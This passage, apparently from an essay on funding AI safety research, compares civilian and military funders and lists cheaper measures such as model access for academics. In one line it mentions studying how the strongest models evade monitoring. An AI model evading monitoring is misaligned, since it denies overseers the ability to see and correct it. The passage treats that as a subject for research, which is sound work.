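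Moving money to civilian agencies would help research on subjects that armies have little reason to study, such as concentrated power. The NSF case suggests it would do less for superhuman alignment unless the agency also changed what it accepts as evidence. Civilian programmes may also be easier to cut, because no military service wants their results.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest cheaper measures, including public lists of neglected topics, subsidised access to advanced models, and tax incentives for companies that submit to independent testing. Access may matter most for oversight research, because academics can't study how the strongest models evade monitoring without access to them. Survey respondents also wanted funders to favour monitoring arrangements outside direct government control, because watching AI agents overlaps with watching the people who use them. An intelligence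 agency is poorly placed to provide such arrangements.
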